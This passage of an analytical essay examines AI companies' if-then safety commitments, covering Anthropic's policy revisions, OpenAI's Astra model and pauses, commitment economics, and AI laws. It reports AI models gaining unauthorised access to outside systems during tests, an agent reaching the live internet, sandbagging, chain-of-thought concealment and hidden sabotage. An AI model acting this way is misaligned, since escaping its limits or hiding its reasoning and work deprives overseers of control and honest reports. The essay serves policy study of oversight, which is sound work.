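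Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its threshold for automated research. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy's change log that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It concluded that its latest model had not reached the threshold, but it did not rely on that judgement alone. It also promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than one it had released the previous autumn.

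If companies applied the "cannot rule out" rule strictly to every action, they would soon have to halt all development, because testers can always imagine an ability that they failed to find. Some people who think the danger is great and near would welcome that. For others, the rule makes more sense if the burden of proof depends on how much the action costs. If a miss would cost M and an unnecessary action would cost C, a company should act when the chance of danger exceeds

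C ÷ (C + M).

With M at 100, an action that costs 1, such as writing a report or adding monitoring, is worth taking when the chance of danger is above 1 percent. An action that costs 10 is worth taking above 9 percent, the break-even point in the earlier example of a company deciding whether to deploy. A long halt that costs 50 is worth taking only when the chance is at least one in three. Being unable to rule out danger is therefore enough reason to take low-cost precautions, but a permanent ban needs better evidence.

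OpenAI uses a small-scale version of this rule in its monitoring. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff therefore know what to do when they are unsure, and they can't delay the decision by asking for more evidence. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches.

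The larger commitments mostly lack a deadline of this kind and tend not to specify how the precautions end. A company that restricts a model because it cannot rule out a danger should write down at the start which results would let it lift the restrictions. Otherwise it may keep them for no reason, or drop them when they become inconvenient.

### How tests fail

A test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that easy tests reassured people only because models still failed them, and that high scores would neither reassure anyone nor prove much. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the training data might have included the answers, and built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. The new test was better, but having to write a replacement after a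 model has passed the old test adds to a company's lead time.

Karnofsky's remedy is to design the hardest practical test early, which he calls a "limit eval". For weapons advice, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Testers would rarely need to run the limit eval, because they could usually rely on tests that are easier to run, provided that a model that fails the easier test would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. A model that passes the limit eval might still lack the dangerous ability in practice, but nobody would have a feasible way to show that. Karnofsky says the company should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability.

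Weak testing can miss an ability that a model already has. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or try a task several times and keep the best attempt. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of single attempts will succeed at least once in 20 attempts 64 percent of the time, and an attacker who can tell which attempt worked needs only one success. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. In the version of its policy adopted that month, it asked testers to match the effort they would expect from a real attacker.

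Anthropic also said that testing every three months had made its teams rush, and it lengthened the interval to six. Under the formula, with a seven-month doubling time and a twofold measurement error, better tests offset the extra three months if they cut the error to about 1.5-fold. With a 3.6-month doubling time, they would have to cut it to about 1.1-fold, and it is hard to believe that any current test is that accurate. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and that analysis matters more as progress speeds up.

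A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's framework calls this "sandbagging" when the model's test results differ significantly from its performance in real conditions. It tells testers to find a method that overcomes the problem, or else to assume the highest ability the model could plausibly be hiding. Testing more often does not help, because a model that hides an ability once can hide it every time. In the formula, this makes the measurement error larger, and all of the error is dangerous because it understates the model's ability.

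This problem is even worse for tests of a model's conduct. OpenAI set traps for Astra in which it could attack the surrounding computer system instead of doing a very difficult task. Astra never did, though an earlier model had tried in 56 percent of similar tests. The newer model may be better behaved, or it may be better at spotting traps. Evidence from ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, would help distinguish between these explanations.

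A threshold can also be so vague that no result would count as crossing it. Two careful people could look at the same trial and disagree about whether a model had given a novice "meaningful" help. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more precise, but the company has revised the wording repeatedly and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic counts progress as having doubled in speed when one year brings as much as two years would have before. METR's uncertainty range for the recent speed-up at Anthropic extends well below and well above twofold, so the best available measurement could not show whether the company had crossed such a threshold.

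OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has a different weakness, because one way of reaching it can be confirmed only after months of rapid progress. A model would have to cut the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and sustain that for several months. Three months at that speed would bring 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. The framework also includes an earlier sign, an AI researcher better than any human, but this is useful only if people can agree on when it has arrived.

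The promised action can also be vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, says the framework's sections on safeguards do not set a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". If a framework promises "sufficient" safeguards and the company decides what is sufficient, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has broken its promise.

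Anthropic argues that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or trigger a response too early, and that a fixed list of controls becomes too rigid as researchers learn more. This is a good reason to let a company replace its tests, but a weaker reason to leave the triggering results undefined, because the company can still write down, before each round of tests, which scores would lead it to act and what it would do. It could then give the same sheet to an outside reviewer and ask whether they would reach the same decision from the same scores.

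## What happened when AI companies reached their own thresholds

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. For more than a year and a half, it judged that its models were below the level at which it had promised stronger safeguards, so nobody could see how well the promise worked. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have had to decide what to do about models that might have reached a serious threshold.

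### Anthropic's safeguards against weapons advice

Anthropic's policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 covered models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic defined these two in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what safeguards would suit models several generations away.

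In October 2024 Anthropic published its plans for meeting ASL-3. To prevent misuse, it would vet customers who needed fewer restrictions, such as safety testers. Classifiers, AI models trained to recognise dangerous material, would check each request, and each answer as the main model wrote it. Afterwards, a model that needed little computing power would pick out suspicious conversations for a stronger model to examine. Staff would also look for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, and fix them quickly. To prevent theft of the weights, Anthropic planned to limit who could reach them, require more than one person's approval, and plant fake weights to catch intruders.

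Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, seven months after publishing these plans and 20 months after its first policy. It was already building the safeguards when it published the plans, so the work took more than seven months. At METR's latest rate, AI time horizons would almost quadruple in seven months, so a company starting the same work now would need a much lower trigger.

In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also narrowed the security half of the standard. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government, from the threats it had to protect against. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The change may have been realistic, since such people are extremely hard to stop, but relaxing a standard just before having to meet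 it gives outsiders a reason to doubt the company's other standards.

The promise made Anthropic build safeguards, including classifiers against biological weapons. The company says it had to treat the safeguards as a requirement for launching new models, and found that it could run them at a reasonable cost. Some other companies have since installed similar classifiers.

### The zone of ambiguity

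Anthropic has used these safeguards without being sure that its models had reached the threshold. By February 2026, its models were passing most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests didn't support a strong argument that it was high either. Anthropic calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity".

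To get better evidence, it supported a large trial in a working laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish. This delay matters more when a trial finds that last year's model gave novices little help, because that doesn't show whether this year's model is safe. If the trial finds that last year's model gave dangerous help, this year's can very probably do the same.

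Anthropic's caution protected the public from its own models but did little to persuade governments or competitors to act. The company had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could show them its evidence and ask them to take precautions too. Instead, it could only tell them that it was taking precautions because it did not know whether its models were dangerous, which gives a government little reason to impose the same precautions on a whole industry.

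### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, led the work. According to GovAI, an AI policy research institute, Anthropic had previously called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this language from version 3.0, along with the implied promise to pause.

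Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- The ambiguous test results had weakened the public case that AI was becoming dangerous.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and now gave priority to competitiveness and economic growth.
- One company could hardly meet the requirements for the higher levels alone. RAND had concluded that its strictest standard for protecting weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

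Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them. It rejected this option because doing so would have defeated the policy's purpose.

The company also argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, they would take the lead and it could no longer do useful safety research. This argument resembles the earlier example of a careless rival and needs the same kind of evidence, particularly because a company has an obvious interest in believing that its competitors are more dangerous.

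The old thresholds also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached one, because doing so could oblige it to pay for expensive safeguards or stop work. Without the promise to pause, the company has less to lose by publishing a worrying result.

Under Anthropic's old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed this threshold two weeks after Anthropic acknowledged how hard it was becoming to rule out that a model had reached it. The new policy kept only a higher threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic now recommends that every company make a "strong argument" for safety at that level, but it has not promised to make one itself. However, its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, its latest model at the time, gave the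 public some of the analysis that the old rule was meant to produce.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics accused Anthropic of making its promise look more binding than it was, and some said they no longer trusted its other commitments. In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out that the policy always contained an exception. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, from October 2024, it could also do so if any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. From then on, Anthropic could have relaxed its safeguards in much the same situation it later gave as a reason for changing the policy.

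Anthropic had therefore promised less than many people thought, although some critics still read the old commitment as stronger than the company now suggests. Williams and Freund also write that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and did not correct it. That complaint is stronger than the claim that Anthropic broke its written terms.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but then it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little to the existing danger even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better to drop the promise openly than to keep one that the company would not follow.

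However, even a promise that a company may break puts pressure on the company to keep it. Williams and Freund accept that releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps action from regulators. They expect a much weaker reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls a risk unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead anyway. They also think the company could have promised more things within its own control, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for releasing models above a certain level.

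Anthropic replaced the old promise with more disclosure. Its regular risk reports assess the overall danger from its models, including unreleased ones if they add significantly to the risk. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding public goals on which it grades itself. One goal was to start ambitious research projects on information security. Anthropic did so within six weeks, then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. These later goals will be a better test, because starting a project is much easier than making it work.

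Williams and Freund mainly object that, under these measures, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. Version 3.0 required outside review only for extremely capable models whose reports Anthropic had heavily redacted. In April, version 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. This partly answers the objection, though Anthropic still writes the reports.

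Version 3.1, also from April, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The company already had this freedom, so the clarification didn't restore the earlier promise. A revision in May changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.0 also left out cyberattacks, which Anthropic had earlier listed as an ability it was assessing. Williams and Freund suggest the company may have judged cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic did restrict some cyber abilities outside the policy by releasing a safer version of its Mythos model in June. But in July, according to The Next Web, it disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured tests. Within six months of the rewrite, cyberattacks had become the most urgent danger at both companies.

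### OpenAI's Astra

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks. Six months later it was developing Astra, which might be Critical. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

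| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Other OpenAI models break into Hugging Face's systems during testing |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| August 18 | It reports a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned reinforcement learning run still on hold |
| August 28 | It restarts the large run |
| September 1 | It announces that Astra is Critical |
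| September 3 | It releases Astra as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI reached its August conclusion after a few days of tests and published it the next day. It paused any work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, encrypted weights and limits on network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions with software tools.

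The stronger evidence came from experts who tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. According to OpenAI, Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. It also found and used two unknown flaws during a test meant to be about known ones.

Thresholds are easier to use when testers can safely attempt the dangerous act. OpenAI took 25 days to settle whether Astra was Critical, while Anthropic still had no clear answer about its models' biological abilities nine months after activating ASL-3. Testers can try a software attack on their own computers and see whether it works, but they can't safely ask novices to make a biological weapon.

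OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing its doubts. A small group of testers got its advanced cyber abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend these to more people working on defence. In tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor. If attempts succeeded or failed independently, somebody who tried eight would have about an even chance of getting past the refusals at least once:

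1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51.

An attacker would still have to get past OpenAI's classifiers and account checks, so the refusal rate alone does not show how often an attack would succeed.

Another safeguard, OpenAI's monitoring of a model's chain of thought for signs of misconduct, had become weaker. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could control this reasoning better than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, the monitors could miss it, and Astra could sometimes hide sabotage too. But Astra behaved better in most other tests, with about half as many flags for serious misconduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient for release.

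### What the framework required

News reports differed on what OpenAI's framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had determined Astra was Critical, and that the framework had committed it to pausing development at that point.

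On that date OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be Critical. The obligation to halt also lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, so the halt can end before anyone has built them. A separate rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but the company's leaders decide what is sufficient.

OpenAI tightened security on a suspicion, before it had to. But it never halted all development of Astra, and work that met the new security requirements continued. This was consistent with the framework if those requirements counted as the specification for a Critical model. The August 7 announcement did not describe them that way, so readers could not tell whether OpenAI thought the duty to halt had begun, had already ended or did not yet apply.

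In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, it was still planning the update, and in September it classified Astra using the 2025 threshold. An expectation like this needs to be tied to a specific event that starts the work. For example, OpenAI could have promised to define the Critical safeguards as soon as any model reached High, which would have given it six months to do so before Astra.

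The threshold also wasn't the only reason for the two-week training pause. OpenAI attributed its slowdown in August to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. In September, it described the two-week pause as following the incident and meant to make its training systems more secure. The suspicion about Astra led to stricter security and wider monitoring, and some work stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted the largest run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

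The slowdown still disrupted OpenAI's research. The company had to stop many research jobs and check them one at a time, and in mid-August its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal", The Next Web reports. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the July break-in. Its framework had tied many safeguards to a model's release, but this danger appeared during the company's own tests.

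### A pause that followed a failed assumption

On September 20, 17 days after OpenAI released Astra, an AI agent in a training run gained limited access to the public internet, though it was supposed to have no live access. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company had also assumed that its monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

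OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. It would resume once it had confirmed the gap was closed and retested the system for weaknesses. On October 24, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training had resumed.

OpenAI stopped more of its work after this incident than after finding that it might have a Critical model. Its assessment of what the models could do hadn't changed, but one of the assumptions that made it acceptable to continue had failed. That failure served much like a warning sign in assumption-based planning. It was also easier to recognise than the crossing of a threshold, because the agent had either reached the internet or it hadn't.

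Stopping after incidents is a poor substitute for acting earlier, because the company learns that an assumption is false only when something goes wrong, and a more capable model might do serious damage the first time. OpenAI began adding earlier checks, and eight days after the incident it proposed requiring written safety arguments before training continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

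### Safeguards without agreement

Thresholds had more effect on the companies that wrote them than on anyone else. Anthropic built its classifiers and OpenAI held back work on Astra, though each company decided for itself what precautions were enough. Other companies copied the idea, and by early 2026 GovAI counted 11 that had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Laws in California, New York and the European Union also drew on these frameworks.

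These laws mainly require companies to publish how they assess and manage the risks. They did not lead governments to act together when a model reached a threshold. OpenAI informed the White House about Astra voluntarily. At the time, the US administration was still designing a process for evaluating models before release, and Axios reported that companies did not know how long a review would take or who would have access to the models.

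The companies also disagreed with each other. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasts OpenAI's August pause with Anthropic's statement four days earlier that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but a regulator could not check this by comparing their thresholds, because OpenAI had acted on a threshold for cyberattacks and Anthropic's policy had no such threshold.

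The break-ins did more to bring the companies together, and after them the leading companies signed a joint letter about pacing AI development. OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. Astra did worse than its predecessor on some tests of this, so such a check could have real consequences for OpenAI. OpenAI also argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors, which is close to Anthropic's reasoning for version 3.0.

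### What people might have promised in 2020

A company can comply with its current policy while doing something it would once have refused to do. People get used to each new ability, and companies revise their thresholds as their models approach them. An advocate of pausing AI has proposed "retroactive if-then commitments", in which companies would ask what commitments they would have written a few years ago and then act as if they had made them.

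For example, somebody in 2020 might have promised to stop if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done things that look like both, and Axios reports that in August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Under the proposal, companies should therefore pause until, at a minimum, safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place. The proposal would have them pause even if it was unclear whether a model had really met the condition, because the purpose is to stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

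Hindsight bias makes this test unreliable. Anyone who writes a 2020 promise in 2026 knows which conditions have come true, and can choose ones that support a pause or ones that don't. Documents written at the time are better evidence. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy shows that the company once thought it should stop if it could not provide adequate safeguards, whatever most of its competitors did.

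Old promises may also have been mistaken. Models can show deceptive behaviour in an experiment long before they are powerful enough to do great harm, but people in 2020 might have assumed that any AI able to deceive its makers would be that powerful. The proposed condition for resuming is also a problem because researchers who disagree about the danger may never agree on the safeguards.

A threshold is still useful if a company has to give reasons for continuing after reaching it. When a model meets a condition that once seemed serious enough to justify stopping, the company can publish what it has learned since then and explain why it now thinks it can continue. Evidence that deception in tests does not lead to harm in ordinary use would be relevant. The company might also be continuing because its competitors are, but that would not show that the original concern was wrong.

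## Making a commitment hold when it becomes costly

A company usually writes an if-then commitment while the threshold is far away and the promise is easy to keep. By the time a model reaches the threshold, keeping the promise may mean losing months of sales and a lead over competitors. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why even sincere promises of this kind can fail.

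One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain where a government wants nobody to build houses. The government announces that it will never pay for flood defences, but if people build anyway, its best choice is then to protect them. Builders can work this out, so they build. The government has learned nothing new and its aims haven't changed, but it made a plan that it would not want to carry out when the time came. Kydland and Prescott called such a plan time-inconsistent.

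A safety promise can fail in the same way. Suppose a company gains 5 by promising to delay a dangerous model, because good researchers want to work there and officials trust it. The company sees a 20 percent chance of having to delay, which would lose it 15, so the expected loss is 3 and the promise is worth making. When the model reaches the threshold, the company already has the 5. It would now lose 15 by delaying but perhaps only 6, in lost trust, by breaking the promise, so it breaks the promise.

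If employees and officials foresee this, they will give the company nothing in return for its promise. The company would do better to agree to a penalty of 10 for breaking the promise. Breaking it would then cost 16, so the company would keep it, people would believe it from the start, and the company would be 2 better off on average. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when one is broken, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. For example, they suggested that new rules for economic policy might take effect only two years after lawmakers passed them.

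### When keeping the promise is the mistake

A promise that nobody can escape may do harm when the facts change. For most of the nineteenth century, Britain promised to exchange its banknotes for a fixed weight of gold. It had suspended payment in 1797, during war with France, and returned to the old rate in 1821. Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland argued in 1995 that the gold standard worked as a rule with an escape clause. A government could suspend payment in a war if it returned to the old rate afterwards, and lenders trusted it more because it returned.

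Britain suspended gold payments again in the First World War and resumed them at the old rate in 1925. British prices had risen too much for that rate, so exporters struggled, but the government kept it until 1931. Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs found in 1985 that countries that left the gold standard early in the Depression generally recovered sooner. People understood that a government could suspend payments in a war, but they had no such understanding about a depression.

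An AI company could likewise bind itself to stop at a test score that later research shows to be harmless. Whether to bind it depends on how often the rule will be wrong and how far people can trust the company without it. Suppose that ignoring a correct alarm costs the public 50 and obeying a mistaken one costs 10. Let f be the chance that the alarm is mistaken, and h the chance that a company free to choose would obey a correct one. If a free company always ignores mistaken alarms, binding it is better when

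10 × f < 50 × (1 − f) × (1 − h).

If the company would obey half the correct alarms without a binding commitment, binding it is better unless more than about 71 percent of alarms are mistaken. If it would obey nine in ten, that threshold falls to a third.

An escape clause could let an outside reviewer excuse the company from its commitment when an alarm is mistaken. It is worth adding only if the reviewer can judge fairly reliably which alarms are mistaken. If half of them are, a rigid rule leads to an average loss of 5. A reviewer who errs one time in ten reduces that loss to 3, but one who errs one time in five raises it to 6, because some of the errors excuse the company when the danger is real.

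When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it cited new facts, such as how little governments had done, and pressure from competitors. New facts are a reason to change a rule, but Anthropic could have foreseen the pressure in 2023, and the promise was supposed to withstand it.

### Two companies that would each pause if the other did

Competition can make a promise fail even if both companies want to keep it. The table below uses invented scores, with company A's result first and company B's second.

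| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 8, 8 | 0, 6 |
| **A continues** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B pauses, A does best by pausing too (8 against 6). If B continues, A does best by continuing (3 against 0). Both pausing and both continuing are therefore stable, and the companies can get stuck with 3 each although both would prefer 8. If r is the chance that B pauses, A should pause when

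8r > 6r + 3(1 − r),

which means when r is above 60 percent. A company that thinks its competitor will probably pause, but is only 55 percent sure, will continue.

Here the companies need reassurance more than punishment. Each could promise to pause once an inspector confirms that the other has stopped, which removes the risk of scoring 0. Countries used this device in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty would take effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had joined.

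Reassurance is not enough if continuing alone becomes more attractive. Suppose the company that continues alone scores 10 instead of 6, because it would dominate the market. Each company then does better by continuing, whether or not the other pauses. To deter cheating on an agreement to pause, a penalty would have to exceed 2 if inspectors caught every violation, or 6 if they caught one in three.

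### Escape clauses and reviewers

Some companies' frameworks let them relax safeguards if a competitor behaves badly. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can check whether it happened, while OpenAI judges the other two itself.

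A clause that applies when *any* competitor is careless is likely to apply often. If a company has ten competitors and each has a 10 percent chance of being careless in a given year, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will be. A narrower clause would apply only if the careless competitor had nearly the same ability as the company and an outside reviewer confirmed it. It should also expire. Under New Zealand's 1989 central-bank law, the government could override the bank's goal of stable prices, but only by a published order lasting at most 12 months.

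Reviewers can be too lenient with the companies that pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013, they randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

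AI companies mostly still choose their own reviewers. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees, which he compares to having supervisors work inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. This could reveal a broken promise much sooner than a published report would. But Anthropic offered the access voluntarily and could withdraw it if the evaluators became inconvenient, so a law would have to guarantee it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced OpenAI's support for two California bills on outside assessment, one of which would set independence standards for AI auditors.

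A company can also make its promise to an official who can enforce it. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about its safety decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that these commitments cover the kinds of decisions behind the Hugging Face break-in, such as how to test a model of unknown ability, and that OpenAI's nonprofit parent must answer for those decisions. OpenAI cannot simply rewrite such an agreement the way it can rewrite its own framework.

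### What the laws require

During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, the AI policy publication Transformer described three ways to enforce if-then commitments. Companies could keep them voluntarily, governments could require companies to write commitments and follow them, or governments could write the commitments themselves. Transformer favoured the second approach because nobody yet knew enough about dangerous abilities to fix the details in law. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have mostly taken this approach.

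California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe:

- the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does when a model reaches them
- how it uses outside assessors and protects the weights of unreleased models
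- how it manages the risks of using models internally.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must arise in certain ways, such as help with weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new model, and must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

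New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely in its final form and applies from January 1, 2027. It requires faster incident reports and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed the ban in their agreement with the governor, so the act no longer has a stopping rule of its own.

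The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers a way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to:

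- assess weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation
- define levels of risk for each model, including at least one that it has not reached
- state in advance which risks they will accept, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable
- send the EU's AI Office a report before release, and normally use independent evaluators.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
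|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Must a company follow its own thresholds? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the code |
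| Does the law set a dangerous ability at which all must stop? | No | No | No |

All three set some numerical thresholds of their own, but mostly to define which developers the law covers. The European Commission comes closest to being able to order a stop. Since August 2026 it has been able to make a developer reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It would have to judge each case, because the law does not list the abilities that justify such an order.

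The American fines are too small to change a leading company's decision. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together earned $1 million about every 17 minutes. The largest European fine is about 11 days of a company's revenue, which could still be less than a long delay would cost. The state laws probably have more effect through making breaches public and banning false statements about catastrophic risk than through their fines.

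SB 53 also lets a company rewrite the framework that the state enforces. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could apparently weaken a threshold, release a model and publish its reasons afterwards. The delay Kydland and Prescott proposed would fix much of this. A company could tighten its framework immediately, but would have to publish any weakening 90 days before relying on it, unless an outside reviewer agreed that there was an emergency.

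### Changing a threshold without a new law

Legislation usually moves far more slowly than AI. Transformer described a scenario in which lawmakers wait until a model crosses a threshold and then take 24 months to pass a law. In that time, METR's time horizon would grow about 11-fold at its older doubling time and about 100-fold at its latest one. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that supporters of AI safety had concentrated on laws that preserve options, such as transparency rules, partly because nobody knew what form AI's effects would take.

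Lawmakers can prepare for this by letting another body change the details. The European Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a rule it writes under powers the original law gives it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, which they can extend to six. The Commission can also list an individual model that is dangerous but falls below the threshold. New York's new office can write regulations. In California, a state department will recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

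Delegation is faster but makes a threshold easier to weaken under pressure. The objection period helps because elected politicians can block a change without writing a new law. Governments could also make rules harder to relax than to tighten, as in the proposal for company frameworks, by requiring a vote before officials relax one.

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. This protects people from an outdated rule, but the rule can expire just when it is needed, because its opponents only have to prevent a vote. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired this way in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. A scheduled review is safer for a rule about catastrophic risk, since the existing rule stays in force until somebody replaces it. Under the Montreal Protocol, experts review the science at least every four years, and members can tighten limits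 for everyone by a two-thirds vote, without a new treaty.

### Thresholds that no model can reach

If a law enforces whatever a company writes, the company has a reason to write thresholds that its models will never reach, or that only it can interpret. An early example is OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI could always decide that a competitor's project was not safety-conscious enough.

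OpenAI's current legal filing, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, also leaves the company a good deal of discretion. OpenAI wrote it to meet the California and European rules, and it sets three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control. Whether a model has reached a tier is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The tiers for loss of control, except those for self-improvement, are still exploratory and may change substantially. The filing covers models that OpenAI has released but only "in some cases" those it uses internally, though the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal tests.

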